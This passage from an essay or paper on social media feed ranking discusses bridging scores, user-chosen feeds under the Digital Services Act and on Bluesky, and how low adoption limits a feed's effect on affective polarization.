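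Bridging can also disadvantage unpopular causes. A campaign for the rights of a small minority may have support from only one side for many years, and a bridging score would keep it low in everyone's feed throughout. The score would also hide an equally one-sided campaign against the minority, but hiding both would favour existing law. If a government required the ranking, this effect would also lead American courts to ask whether the government was promoting its own idea of balance.

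One way to limit polarization is to let users choose their feed. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but they needn't make it the default. Bluesky goes further and lets people subscribe to feeds that other users have designed. Choice avoids the objection that a company or a state is imposing its values, but it also loses most of the effect on polarization. Only about a quarter of the X users studied by Gauthier and colleagues had been using the chronological feed, and people who enjoy hostile posts have little reason to pick a feed without them.

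In the recommender model, users end up in the same camps whether they pick their favourite items themselves or software picks those items for them. Choice would help there only if it widened the range of items available, for instance by adding feeds that don't combine issues along party lines. Low adoption could also limit the effect. If one user in ten adopted a ranking that reduced affective polarization by 0.04 standard deviations, the average across all users would fall by 0.004, unless those users' own posts changed what everyone else reads.
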